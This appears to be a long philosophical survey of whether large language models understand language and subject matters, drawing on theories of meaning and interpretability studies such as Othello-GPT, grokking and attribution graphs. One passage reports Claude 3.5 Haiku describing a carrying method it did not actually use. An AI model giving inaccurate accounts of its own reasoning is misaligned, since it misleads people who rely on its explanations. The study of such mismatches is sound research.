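- Does it have referential semantics because of external causes, such as the people who wrote its training text?
- Do only chatbots have referential semantics, because they learn from people's responses?

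Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations of answers. Søgaard notes that a theorist arguably can't credit external causes in general and also restrict reference to chatbots, which would leave 12. He finds defenders for five combinations and adds one of his own.

| What LLMs have | Source of reference | Whom Søgaard places here |
|---|---|---|
| No semantics | None | Searle; Bender and Koller; Landgrebe and Smith |
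| Inferential semantics | None | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Inferential and referential semantics | Internal structure | Lyre |
| Inferential and referential semantics | A history of use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Inferential semantics, and referential semantics only in chatbots | Human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Inferential and referential semantics | Both internal structure and history | Søgaard himself |

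These labels simplify some of the views. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, don't always require human feedback. But the people in the table mostly agree about how LLMs are built and trained. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, says that disagreements about LLMs rest less on what the systems do than on which theory of meaning philosophers use to interpret it. Leighton goes too far in adding that most parties agree LLMs lack mental states, since Cappelen and Dever think LLMs have them.

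Havlík concludes that LLMs can understand language if one accepts his assumptions about awareness, syntax and grounding, none of which is a finding about a particular model. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) ask what would count as satisfactory semantics, and whether linking expressions to a database of facts would be enough. Søgaard requires only a world model for inferential semantics and counts a public database like Wikidata as one, whereas Searle would regard such a database as only more symbols.

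Søgaard's objection to the view that only chatbots refer shows that verdicts about understanding can differ even when the models do not. Suppose a base model already handles conversation so well that the further training meant to turn it into a chatbot leaves every weight unchanged. The chatbot and the base model are then identical, but on this view the chatbot's words refer to things and the base model's words do not. If people uploaded and copied both, only some of the identical files online would understand language.

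Søgaard finds this absurd. An externalist doesn't have to agree, because history can matter without leaving a trace, as with a perfectly forged banknote. But the two files would produce the same answer to every question, so the supposed difference couldn't help anyone decide whether to rely on one of them.

Other parts of the dispute depend more on evidence. Researchers have compiled bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages, without using any translations. Søgaard argues that this would have been impossible if LLMs had learned only syntax and the relations between words, so they must have some referential semantics too. That conclusion seems premature, because the method works by relying on words being related to one another in similar ways in both languages, and a defender of purely inferential semantics can say that it needs nothing more. Søgaard claims only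 "weak" referential semantics, a link to some representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image model, and not to the world itself. Whether that counts as reference at all is another question for a theory of meaning.

Changing the question does not remove the problem, because theories of understanding disagree too. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who want to know whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has decoded internal states that correspond to the main features of anxiety. Dr A has excellent benchmark scores for the system, Dr E has studied its training and history, and Dr P has a theory about whether it experiences anxiety. They could all reach different conclusions without anyone getting a fact wrong. In its summary of the framework, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that good behaviour and benchmark results are enough for understanding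 on an ability-based account. Dr M would not accept that.

The change may still be worth making. Dr M and Dr A disagree about which facts matter most, but both study things that differ between good and bad systems. By contrast, if LLMs lack intentions, probably all of them do, and nearly all of them learned from text that people wrote. However, Dr E and Dr P bring back some of the old disputes. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. The therapist has never met another patient, Alex B., but she is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says the therapist understands only the first Alex is treating history as relevant to understanding, just as externalists treat it as relevant to reference.

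### A doctor who must decide whether to trust an answer

Queloz and Beckmann start from the practical need to decide how far to trust a model's output. When a model suggests an intriguing diagnosis for a puzzling case, they say, the doctor needs to know whether it has grasped how the causes, symptoms and treatments of the disease fit together, or is only parroting medical language. A judge with an AI-generated sentencing recommendation has a similar problem, because the recommendation might reflect how the precedents bear on this defendant or only a surface resemblance to other cases.

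A doctor who uses a language model for diagnosis could avoid all talk of understanding by describing the model as a mathematical function that turns an input text into probabilities for the next token. This is correct, but it applies equally to the model's accurate diagnoses and its absurd ones. She could instead say that the model matches patterns, but then she needs to know which ones, since patterns in how a disease works deserve more trust than patterns in how people write about it.

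She might look at the model's record instead. A score of 95% on a diagnostic benchmark is encouraging, but a model could reach it by relying on shortcuts that will fail in an unfamiliar case. The model's record with real patients like this one would be better evidence, but which patients are relevantly similar depends on what is causing the illness, and that is what she asked the model to find out.

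That leaves the process that produced the answer. She could ask whether the model is sensitive to the factors that make a difference to the disease, or whether it would still succeed with new cases. She could also ask whether its diagnosis fits what it says about complications and treatment, or whether it has found a rule behind many separate cases. Philosophers have proposed each of these as what understanding consists in. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument, because the doctor has brought back the concept she was trying to avoid. In outline:

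1. People must sometimes decide whether to trust a model's answer in a new case.
2. To do so, they must distinguish answers that depend on how the subject works from answers that depend on superficial cues.
3. Purely mathematical or statistical descriptions do not draw this distinction.
4. Any description that does draw it brings back the connections that people associate with understanding.
5. Therefore people who need to make these decisions cannot do without some concept of understanding, whatever they call it.

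Premise 4 is open to doubt. A doctor also has to decide whether to trust a blood test, and she can do that by learning what interferes with it, without asking whether it understands anything. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a blood test does one job under known conditions, while she consults the model about cases that nobody prepared it for. That difference is real, but it may show only that she needs a rich notion of reliability. Many people think understanding also involves beliefs or consciousness, and her predicament doesn't require the model to have either. Queloz and Beckmann say that the debate over AI understanding is about the connections she has brought back. This is true of much of the recent debate, but not of Searle's argument.

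Leyton-Brown and Shoham would object earlier, when the doctor gives up on the model's record. They think that answering questions well is all there is to understanding. They define a domain by a set of questions with a probability for each, a set of possible answers that includes "I don't know", and a rule S that gives every answer a score from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". If ans(q) is the system's answer to question q, then the system understands the domain when both of these hold for a question drawn at random:

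average of S(q, ans(q)) ≥ PG

probability that S(q, ans(q)) = 0 is at most RID

PG is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and RID is a very small number, such as 0.001. The system may make mistakes and admit ignorance, but it must almost never say anything ridiculous. Nobody can ask every question, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham rely on random samples. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is ridiculous, an examiner would have to ask roughly 3,000 questions and get no ridiculous answers. They argue that asking for explanations can reduce the number of questions needed, because a good explanation of one answer also answers many similar questions. By their criteria, the LLMs of 2024 understood only very narrow domains, such as the names of capital cities, but that finding is too old to be much evidence about current models.

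This would be a sensible way to examine a student, but it helps the doctor less. Its guarantees apply to questions drawn at random, and she consulted the model because her patient was unusual. Ridiculous answers could be very rare overall but common in cases like hers.

Queloz and Beckmann aim their argument at people who want to describe LLMs only in mathematical terms. One can also turn it against the semantic framing, though they do not. Suppose philosophers agree that the words LLMs produce have their ordinary meanings. This would be true of both a sound diagnosis and a lucky guess. On an externalist view, "preeclampsia" refers to preeclampsia even in a sentence that gets everything about the disease wrong. If philosophers agree that the words are meaningless, that will also apply to both answers. Either way, a doctor who needs to tell the two answers apart is no better off than she was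 with the mathematical description. Queloz and Beckmann come close to saying this when they write that the question can no longer be whether our concept of understanding applies to AI systems as a class, since the doctor needs to distinguish between systems and between their outputs.

Søgaard gives an example of what a purely historical theory leaves out. Two models learn from the same text but start with different random weights. Both complete "Benny slams the ____" with "door", the first because it associates slamming with doors and the second because it associates Benny with doors. The second model may then output that Benny eats the door for breakfast. Yet both models have the same connection with the people who wrote the text, so a theory based only on this connection gives no reason to say that the first model understands better.

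A defender of the semantic framing can reply that grasp of meaning also comes in degrees, so no single verdict is needed. Lyre, for example, thinks a model can be more or less grounded. Researchers can also ask how well one particular model grasps "seizure" or "thanked by", which is a good answer to the complaint about treating LLMs as a class.

A doctor and a first-year student may understand the words of a diagnosis equally well, although only the doctor can judge whether the diagnosis is right. Someone who defends framing the question as one about language could insist that the doctor grasps "preeclampsia" more fully, because the word's inferential role includes what medicine has found out about the disease. But then, to learn how well a model grasps the word, we would have to investigate how well it understands preeclampsia, and it would hardly matter whether we said we were asking about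 the word or the disease.

### Subjects other than words

Leyton-Brown and Shoham observe that we never simply say that someone understands. We say that they understand arithmetic, magnetism, Buddhism or human emotions, so a claim about understanding needs a scope. Naming a subject isn't enough to specify the scope, because we expect more of a prize-winning mathematician than of a 15-year-old when we ask whether they understand arithmetic. Most people who use LLMs want to know about things like illnesses, contracts or software, and a patient who asks a chatbot about her blood pressure is unlikely to wonder whether it knows English.

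Many deep learning systems do not use language. Freeborn describes a network that receives a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers and estimates the probability that the picture shows a cat. Other networks predict the shapes of proteins or play games. It makes sense to ask whether a protein predictor has grasped anything about proteins, even though the question of whether it understands what words mean does not apply.

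Freeborn thinks that researchers have long been asking such questions under other names. They often avoid the word "understanding" because it seems vague, and argue instead about whether networks generalise or merely memorise their training data. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that networks with millions of weights could learn completely random labels perfectly, yet the same kind of network did well on new examples when the labels were real. So a network with enough weights to memorise all its training data can still generalise, contrary to what some had expected. This result is as relevant to an LLM as to an image classifier, and it doesn't depend on a theory of word meaning. Researchers can compare all these systems by asking whether they grasp a subject, including the majority that a question about language would leave out.

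An LLM is a special case, however, because it learned from language and answers in language. The patient asks about her blood pressure in words, and the model replies in words. If it systematically confused blood pressure with blood sugar when it read or wrote, she could not benefit from anything it had grasped about either. This may be partly why Freeborn puts the question about language first.

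*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues the opposite, that understanding the world is a prerequisite for understanding language. On that view, LLMs cannot understand their own conversations, because they only read text in training. The example of the nursing student who read about preeclampsia suggests that neither order holds in general. She had to know something about blood pressure to follow the sentence in her textbook, and she then learned more about the disease by reading further. People use each kind of understanding to build the other, and a model might too.

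Defays raises a more radical doubt about his own classification. He asks whether it still makes sense to treat reasoning, models of the world and some grasp of other people's intentions as separate forms of understanding if they all emerge from training on language. It probably does, because it is possible to have one ability without another even when both have the same origin. Many people have studied both chemistry and history by reading, and some of them understand only one.

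Asking about words first also has practical advantages. Schüle regards his narrow question about words and sentences as a step towards the broader question of understanding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* likewise treats semantic competence as a more tractable notion than understanding. This approach is sound when researchers can say what they are testing, such as whether a model draws the right conclusions from "thanked by". It is less convincing for semantic competence as a whole, because Søgaard found many incompatible accounts of it.

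### What the inside of a model is evidence for

Researchers can now examine a model's internal structure, and how much their findings reveal depends on the question they ask. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* assumes that understanding something means grasping how its aspects are connected. Suppose researchers find that a model's internal states for a disease, its causes and its symptoms are connected much as they are in patients, and that the model relies on these connections when it answers. Under the paper's assumption, this would be direct evidence that the model understands something about the disease.

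The same finding is less direct evidence about meaning. It is strong evidence if meaning lies in inferential role, very weak evidence if meaning requires intentions, and irrelevant if history alone fixes reference. This comparison is again a reconstruction, since Beckmann and Queloz use the evidence to assess understanding and do not contrast that question with one about meaning.

Even a theorist who cares about structure may find the evidence ambiguous. Søgaard proposes that a model has inferential semantics if it has a world model, which he describes as a broad network of everyday concepts with recognisable relations between them. He admits this is hard to test. A model that has learned to tell verbs from nouns, a matter of syntax, may look much like one that has learned to tell processes from things.

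But that ambiguity is just as much a problem for someone asking whether a model grasps a domain. If researchers can't tell whether an internal state marks verbs or processes, they can't tell whether the model has learned anything about processes. They need some reason to think a model's states are about preeclampsia before they can count the connections among those states as a grasp of it. Queloz and Beckmann recognise this, holding that a model deserves trust when its internal organisation matches the structure of the domain "under an independently warranted interpretation" of its states. The evidence is therefore direct only once someone has supplied such an interpretation.

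### Does content come first?

This suggests a strong argument for keeping questions about meaning at the centre of the debate:

1. A system can grasp a subject only if it has internal states that are about that subject.
2. Whether its states are about anything depends on what gives them their content.
3. Therefore nobody can establish that an LLM grasps a subject without taking a view on what gives its states content.

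This problem arises even with EQUATION, which multiplies 0.5 by 9.8 by the square of a number t. The result could be the distance in metres that an object falls in t seconds, or the kinetic energy in joules of a 9.8-kilogram object moving at t metres per second. Nothing in the calculation makes one reading more correct than the other, and unless something outside it does, it is odd to say that EQUATION understands falling objects but not moving ones.

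Freeborn deals with this by requiring a system to have both an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions, and stable "bridge principles" that connect the model with its target. For EQUATION, the connection might be that people measure t with a stopwatch and compare the result with measured falls. So an account of understanding designed for systems without language still needs something very like grounding. People who think that LLMs have no grounding at all will be no more willing to say that LLMs understand medicine than that they understand English. Landgrebe and Smith describe an LLM as a machine that applies a gigantically long equation to its inputs, and they find nothing that it could be said to understand.

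One answer is that internal states can have content even if the system doesn't understand public words. The mechanic who can't read the Korean manual has thoughts about valves, and a crow that learns to open a latch presumably has an internal state about the latch. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that LLMs have such states too. Its main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 LLM. The feature became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, described it as "the colored bridge in SF" or showed a picture of it. It responded only weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

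The last result shows that the feature affects what the model writes and doesn't just accompany mentions of the bridge. To be about the bridge, a state must also be able to be wrong, and Beckmann and Queloz mention two ways to meet this requirement. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge whether a concept is applied correctly. Others require a function acquired through selection, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can provide.

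This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a system must understand a public language before it can grasp a subject. It doesn't defeat the argument above, which doesn't involve public language. Templeton and colleagues' tests show that the feature affects what Claude writes about the bridge. Whether this makes the feature about the bridge, rather than about a large family of patterns in texts and pictures, depends on a theory of what determines content. Most of Søgaard's positions could therefore be restated with "internal state" in place of "word". The requirement also seems too easy to meet through other people's judgments, because people can judge that a kitchen scale is wrong without supposing that it has a concept of weight.

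In practice, however, the doctor doesn't need a theory of content. She needs the model to have an internal state that reliably correlates with preeclampsia, however the patient is described, and to use that state accordingly. Researchers can check this without deciding whether the state is about preeclampsia in the philosopher's sense. A philosopher who thinks that nothing has content without consciousness could accept their results and agree that the doctor should trust the model, but still refuse to say that it understands the disease.

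### Meaning what one says

People often want more than reliability from those who tell them things. When a consultant asserts "This is preeclampsia", she commits herself to its truth. A nurse can act on her word, and the hospital can ask her to justify the diagnosis or blame her if she was careless. All this seems to depend on her meaning what she says. A defender of the semantic framing can argue that a model's grasp of medicine, however good, would not by itself allow it to assert anything, give testimony or take responsibility.

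People may be able to learn from a model that can do none of these things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that LLMs' outputs mean anything, but in another version of their paper, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, they grant that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from those outputs. A reader who gains knowledge this way uses the output much as they would use a thermometer, without taking anyone's word for it. But a thermometer gives people knowledge only if it works properly, so the reader still needs the model's answers to track the facts about the disease.

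Leighton separates two abilities that responsible speakers combine. They are responsive to norms, adjusting their claims when challenged and repairing misunderstandings. They also own those norms, treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable. Leighton thinks LLMs have only the first ability. If a chatbot says that the capital of France is Paris, people can infer that Paris is in France, and the chatbot will respond to corrections, but it does not stand behind the claim as a person would. Leighton also points out that maps and diagrams have content but no intentions, and that the words "I now pronounce you" get their meaning partly from the speaker's role. The chatbot's sentence could therefore be meaningful without a responsible speaker.

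Responsibility is a good reason to care whether LLMs mean what they say, but it requires more than understanding the words. A ten-year-old can understand "This is preeclampsia" once somebody has explained the term, but no hospital would hold him to it as a diagnosis. Even a thorough grasp of the disease would not be enough, since a model could have that while the hospital remained answerable for what the model told patients. Whether an LLM can make commitments of its own is a further question, and answering it would tell the doctor little about whether this diagnosis is right.

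### Naming the system and the target

Chen and colleagues' question, "Does S understand T?", has room for all these inquiries, because T can be preeclampsia, contract law or a particular patient as well as language. They suggest that the relevant notion of understanding may vary with the target, so that understanding a programming language might be quite different from understanding a person. They also distinguish four levels at which people can specify S:

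- A base system is a general kind of technology, as in "Do LLMs understand language?"
- A trained system is a particular model with fixed weights.
- An embedded system is a trained model with access to resources such as the internet or a person's instructions.
- A distributed system is a combination, such as a model and the person prompting it, considered as a unit. It might understand something that none of its parts understands alone.

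Much of the dispute about meaning concerns base systems. The doctor is probably using an embedded system, and she and the model together may form a distributed system that understands the case better than either would alone. Chen and colleagues recommend first specifying S and T, then saying which notion of understanding is at issue and whether the system's history or experience matters. Investigators should then check whether their evidence supports the claim, and narrow the claim if necessary, before answering.

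Their example of legal understanding shows why these steps are useful. GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A law graduate with that score very likely understands a good deal of law, because people who do well on the exam usually have relevant experience and can apply what they know to new cases. GPT-4 had never practised law, and its score might not have reflected the same ability to handle new cases. Showing that it understood the English in the questions would not settle whether it understood the law. An investigator could begin with a narrower claim, such as that GPT-4 without internet access understands the rules of contract law in the exam, and test it by changing the facts of the cases.

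Sometimes language is what matters. A hospital that wants a model to translate consent forms into Vietnamese needs the translation to mean exactly what the original means. A model might do this well without knowing why preeclampsia raises blood pressure.

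## What the evidence shows about models' understanding of subject matters

Translating "preeclampsia" correctly doesn't show whether a model understands anything about the disease. Researchers can partly check this by examining the model's internal workings while it works on a medical case, and they have done the same for arithmetic and a board game. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* sorts such findings into three increasingly demanding levels, in which a model forms concepts, connects them into facts, or finds principles behind the facts.

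### Concepts as directions

Each vector inside a model corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. As the layers revise the vector for a token, the point moves. Many researchers think models represent things as directions in this space, which they call features. If one direction stands for furriness, for example, text about a cat will move the point far in that direction.

A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by representing features as directions that overlap slightly, which causes some interference between them. As a result, each unit in the network takes part in many features, and researchers learn little from looking at single units. They therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the model's activity with a much larger set of units, penalising it for using more than a few at once. If this works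 as intended, each unit in the second network responds to one thing, which researchers can identify from the texts that activate the unit most strongly.

Templeton and colleagues used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responded to transport infrastructure of every kind, even wormholes. They also forced the bridge feature to a chosen strength, a technique called steering. This made Claude claim to be the bridge and bring conversations on any subject back to it.

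The experiment set the feature far outside its normal range, so we can learn little from the result about how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer. Even a perfect bridge feature would show only that the model has connected many descriptions of the same thing. It would not show that the model knows other facts about the bridge, just as a person can recognise the bridge in photographs without knowing when it opened.

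### From symptoms to a diagnosis

To represent facts about the Golden Gate Bridge, a model has to connect features with one another. Much of this happens in the parts of each layer that process one token's vector at a time. When the bridge feature is strongly active, learned weights can activate features for San Francisco and for a 1937 opening date, and suppress the feature for Los Angeles.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced connections like these in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked on a medical case that Queloz and Beckmann describe in detail. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to complete a sentence naming the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances",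 followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a word that did not appear in the prompt.

Claude could have produced these answers because such words often occur together in medical texts, or it could have first identified the disease and then its other signs. To find out which, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which between prompt and answer. They trained a replacement network to imitate the model's computation with units that were easier to interpret, calculated how much each feature added to later ones, and kept only the most important of the millions of connections.

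In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its remaining signs. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, another possible explanation of her pain, were also active. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia feature, Claude's leading suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, which fits the alternative diagnosis. If the answer had depended only on links between the words in the prompt and "visual disturbances", inhibiting the feature should have made little difference.

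This is good evidence that Claude had connected the disease with its signs and used the connection. But it comes from a single prompt, and the graph only approximates the model, with everything it fails to capture grouped together as error. The "preeclampsia feature" is also several related features with much the same role, given one name for convenience.

The experiment also doesn't show how much Claude understood about preeclampsia. A student who had memorised a list of the signs of preeclampsia could also identify the disease from the patient's signs and then name the next sign on the list, without knowing that damaged blood vessels cause both the high blood pressure and the protein in the urine. To test for explanatory understanding, researchers would have to change the case as well as the model. They could say that the woman had already given birth, or that a drug had lowered her blood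 pressure, and see whether the right features and conclusions changed.

### Keeping track of a game

Many facts change while someone is describing them. Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board, is a convenient test of whether a model can track such changes. Players must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

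Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model almost always produced legal moves. This held even when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

The researchers then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a fact, such as the state of a square, from another network's activity. The simplest probes, which look for a single direction in that activity, did badly, but more complex ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes work almost perfectly if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", because Othello-GPT represents the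 board from the viewpoint of the player about to move.

Freeborn points out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. To test whether Othello-GPT uses it, Li and colleagues changed the model's internal record of a disc without changing the list of moves. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

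Training on better games seems to have changed how the model related the squares to one another. In a version trained on random games, a predicted move depended mainly on the squares that made it legal. A version trained on championship games also relied on distant squares that had no effect on legality, as an expert player would. This is closer to understanding the position as a whole.

Othello-GPT doesn't always rely on its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that it seemed to use this representation less late in the game, perhaps because simpler methods are good enough when few moves remain. Other researchers have found narrow rules in the model, including one that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 next to certain discs. A 64-square board is also far simpler to represent than a patient's condition.

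### Might a feature represent nothing?

A sceptic can object that labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "my disc" describe only how researchers interpret a model's features. Any network that compresses its data well will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the data, whether or not those states represent anything. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the objection with a climate model. A program designed to detect jet streams could find them in the model's numbers even if no variable in the model stood for a jet stream, and nobody would say that the model understood jet streams.

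Sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying models' internals, add to the doubt because they sometimes pick up statistical artefacts. In one study, they produced interpretable features even from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

Beckmann and Queloz reply with evidence from Othello-GPT. They note that simple probes can read the board from the model, so the model doesn't encode it in a complicated way. They also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, so a plot of them looks rather like a board. This resemblance is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because Li and colleagues saw a fainter version of it in probes trained on random transformations of the moves, and nobody has shown that the model uses the layout.

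Their best reply is that changing the model's internal board changes its moves in the right way. An accidental correlation gives no reason to expect that, and neither does the climate model as they describe it. The sceptic can still deny that the internal state is about a board, since Othello-GPT has never interacted with one. Interventions can't settle that dispute, which depends on theories of what gives a state its content. They do show that the model keeps an up-to-date record structured like the game and uses it to produce moves. Nobody has published tests this thorough for most of the millions of features that autoencoders have found, so the labels on those features deserve more caution.

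### From a table to a rule

A model's record of the board covers the facts that hold now, while the highest of the three levels concerns rules that cover many facts at once. The clearest example is a tiny network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. To add 55 and 71, you start at 55 and count forward 71 places, returning to 0 after 112, and land on 13.

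Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on some of the 12,769 possible sums, without giving it any other information about addition. It soon got all of these right and most of the others wrong, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this sort of delayed improvement "grokking".

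The researchers worked out what the network was doing. In outline, its procedure is:

1. Turn each number into an angle, so that 113 steps make a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Add the two angles with a rule from school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a matching rule for the sine. Both need only multiplication and addition. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the network needs no separate step for going past 112.
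3. Give every possible answer a score according to how well its angle matches the total.
4. Do the same on several circles that turn at different speeds, and add up the scores.

If a and b are the numbers to be added, c is a possible answer, and k is how many times faster a circle turns than the slowest possible one, then the total score of c is:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

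The right answer scores 1 on every circle. The network needs more than one circle because, on a slow circle, the right answer's neighbours score almost as well. A fast circle separates them from the right answer, but it goes round several times, so it also gives high scores to some numbers further away. The network used five circles, but two are enough to show this for 55 + 71.

| Possible answer | Slow circle (k = 1) | Fast circle (k = 10) | Total |
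|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 1.848 |
| 24 | 0.819 | 0.986 | 1.805 |

The researchers switched off either this procedure or everything else at various points in training, and found that the network had been building the procedure gradually while it still relied on the memorised table. Its answers to new sums improved sharply only when it discarded the table, which it did because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions. Freeborn repeated the experiment with 60% of the sums and reports that without the penalty a network goes on memorising indefinitely.

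Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, since it unifies thousands of facts under a true principle and applies that principle to new cases. It is much more like EQUATION than LOOK-UP. But it can answer only one kind of what-if question, about what the total would be if the numbers were different. The angles in its weights are for a clock with 113 positions, so it cannot work out totals on a clock with 12. It seems better to say that the network has grasped a rule than that it understands why the rule holds.

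### Months, days and plain numbers

We can learn little about chatbots from a network trained only on sums. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August.

Earlier research showed that language models arrange the months on a circle with 12 positions and the days of the week on one with 7. Adding on these circles would be convenient, since December would be followed by January. According to Queloz and Beckmann, however, Llama does nearly all its adding with the same 28 neurons (units of the network) in its 18th layer, whether the question is about months, days, hours or plain numbers. To find the month eight months after June, it converts June to 6 and adds 8 to get 14. Later layers then convert 14 to 2, and 2 to February.

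The 28 neurons also use circles, but with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions, which suit decimal numbers. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a position on the circle with 5 positions but have different positions on the circle with 20.

Llama evidently uses one method to answer questions that look quite different. If it always uses this method, its success with months is some reason to trust it with hours. But in a 2025 study, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in Llama-3 as a collection of heuristics, each of which works only for a limited range of numbers. So even for addition in closely related models, researchers have found both a shared general mechanism and a set of narrow heuristics.

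### Several routes to one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining at least two partial methods. One uses remembered sums to estimate that the total is near 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the final digits, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers could see that Claude had not used it. People also misreport how they reached an answer, but a pupil who can describe carrying has usually practised it. Claude's ability to explain the sum seems to have little to do with its ability to do it.

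A model can also have more than one complete way of doing a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports twenty searches of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for a circuit, meaning a small set of connections that can maintain the model's performance on a task with all the others switched off. Each search penalised reusing connections found by earlier ones. The searches found several sufficient circuits with little overlap. If the model had only one circuit for the task, they should have kept returning to it. The researchers could also exclude any one of the three connections that had at first seemed to form a common core, and the model still had a circuit that worked without it.

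Backup components make a model robust. For example, GPT-2 has to retrieve "Mary" to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. If researchers suppress a component that copies the name, other components in later layers copy it instead.

Mechanisms within a model can also interfere with each other. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly identifies whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. Other mechanisms in the same model respond to how plausible the statements sound, and they often override the circuit. The model therefore tends to reject a valid argument that apples are institutions, because its premises are absurd, while accepting an equally valid one about apples and fruit.

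### Defining a rhyme and failing to make one

A person who can explain a simple rhyme scheme can normally follow it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the same is true of LLMs. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

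Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake village fronts that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their view, the correct definition gives an illusion of understanding. Examiners can test a student with a definition and a few applications because people who get these right rarely fail in bizarre ways elsewhere. If models do fail in such ways, as the example suggests, the same exam is much weaker evidence of what they understand.

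Queloz and Beckmann object that a Potemkin village has nothing behind the front, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise its own mistake. We can't tell from the wrong rhyme whether the model lacked a mechanism for applying the rule, failed to activate it, or misapplied it, or whether something else overrode it. Their criticism of the word "illusion" is fair, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o had such a mechanism, and having one would not have helped someone who wanted a poem.

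A similar split appears in more practical work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested LLMs on making compiled programs run better and on choosing good settings for training a machine-learning model. Both tasks depend on how computers behave, not on how people use words. He measured how often the models' actions succeeded and how often their explanations matched the measurements. Where the models could observe little of what determined the outcome, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher for actions than for explanations. Where they could observe a good deal, it was 30 points higher for explanations.

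The models' explanations sounded equally coherent in both settings, so a user could not have predicted from the wording which kind of failure would occur. Because there were only two tasks, something other than how much the models could observe might explain the difference, and Chacón Sartori does not claim to have isolated the cause. The overall gap of 61 points is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33 to 91. Still, the result makes it risky to treat a good explanation as a sign that a model will act well, or the reverse.

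### Fractured or polyphonic?

Freeborn agrees with Queloz and Beckmann that neural networks can have real understanding and that this understanding is often disunited, but they disagree about how to interpret the disunity.

Freeborn calls the understanding fractured. He judges it against an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few principles expressed in natural variables explain many phenomena. A typical network instead has a patchwork of local solutions. He illustrates the difference with two systems that learned from a few of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned how the planet's position in the sky varied with the date. It fitted the observations but had nothing that corresponded to an orbit. Freeborn built Kepler's discovery that the orbit is an ellipse round the Sun into the other system, which only had to find the ellipse's measurements. It arrived at an eccentricity,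 or departure from a circle, of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

He argues that patchworks are common because a large network has room for them, training tends to reach a partial solution before a general one, and there is little pressure to reorganise once the error is low. Modular addition was an exception because weight decay supplied that pressure and there was a simple rule to find. On this account, a small change to a question can move it from a region where the network's method works well to one where it works badly. That would help explain why models can solve very hard problems but fail at easy ones.

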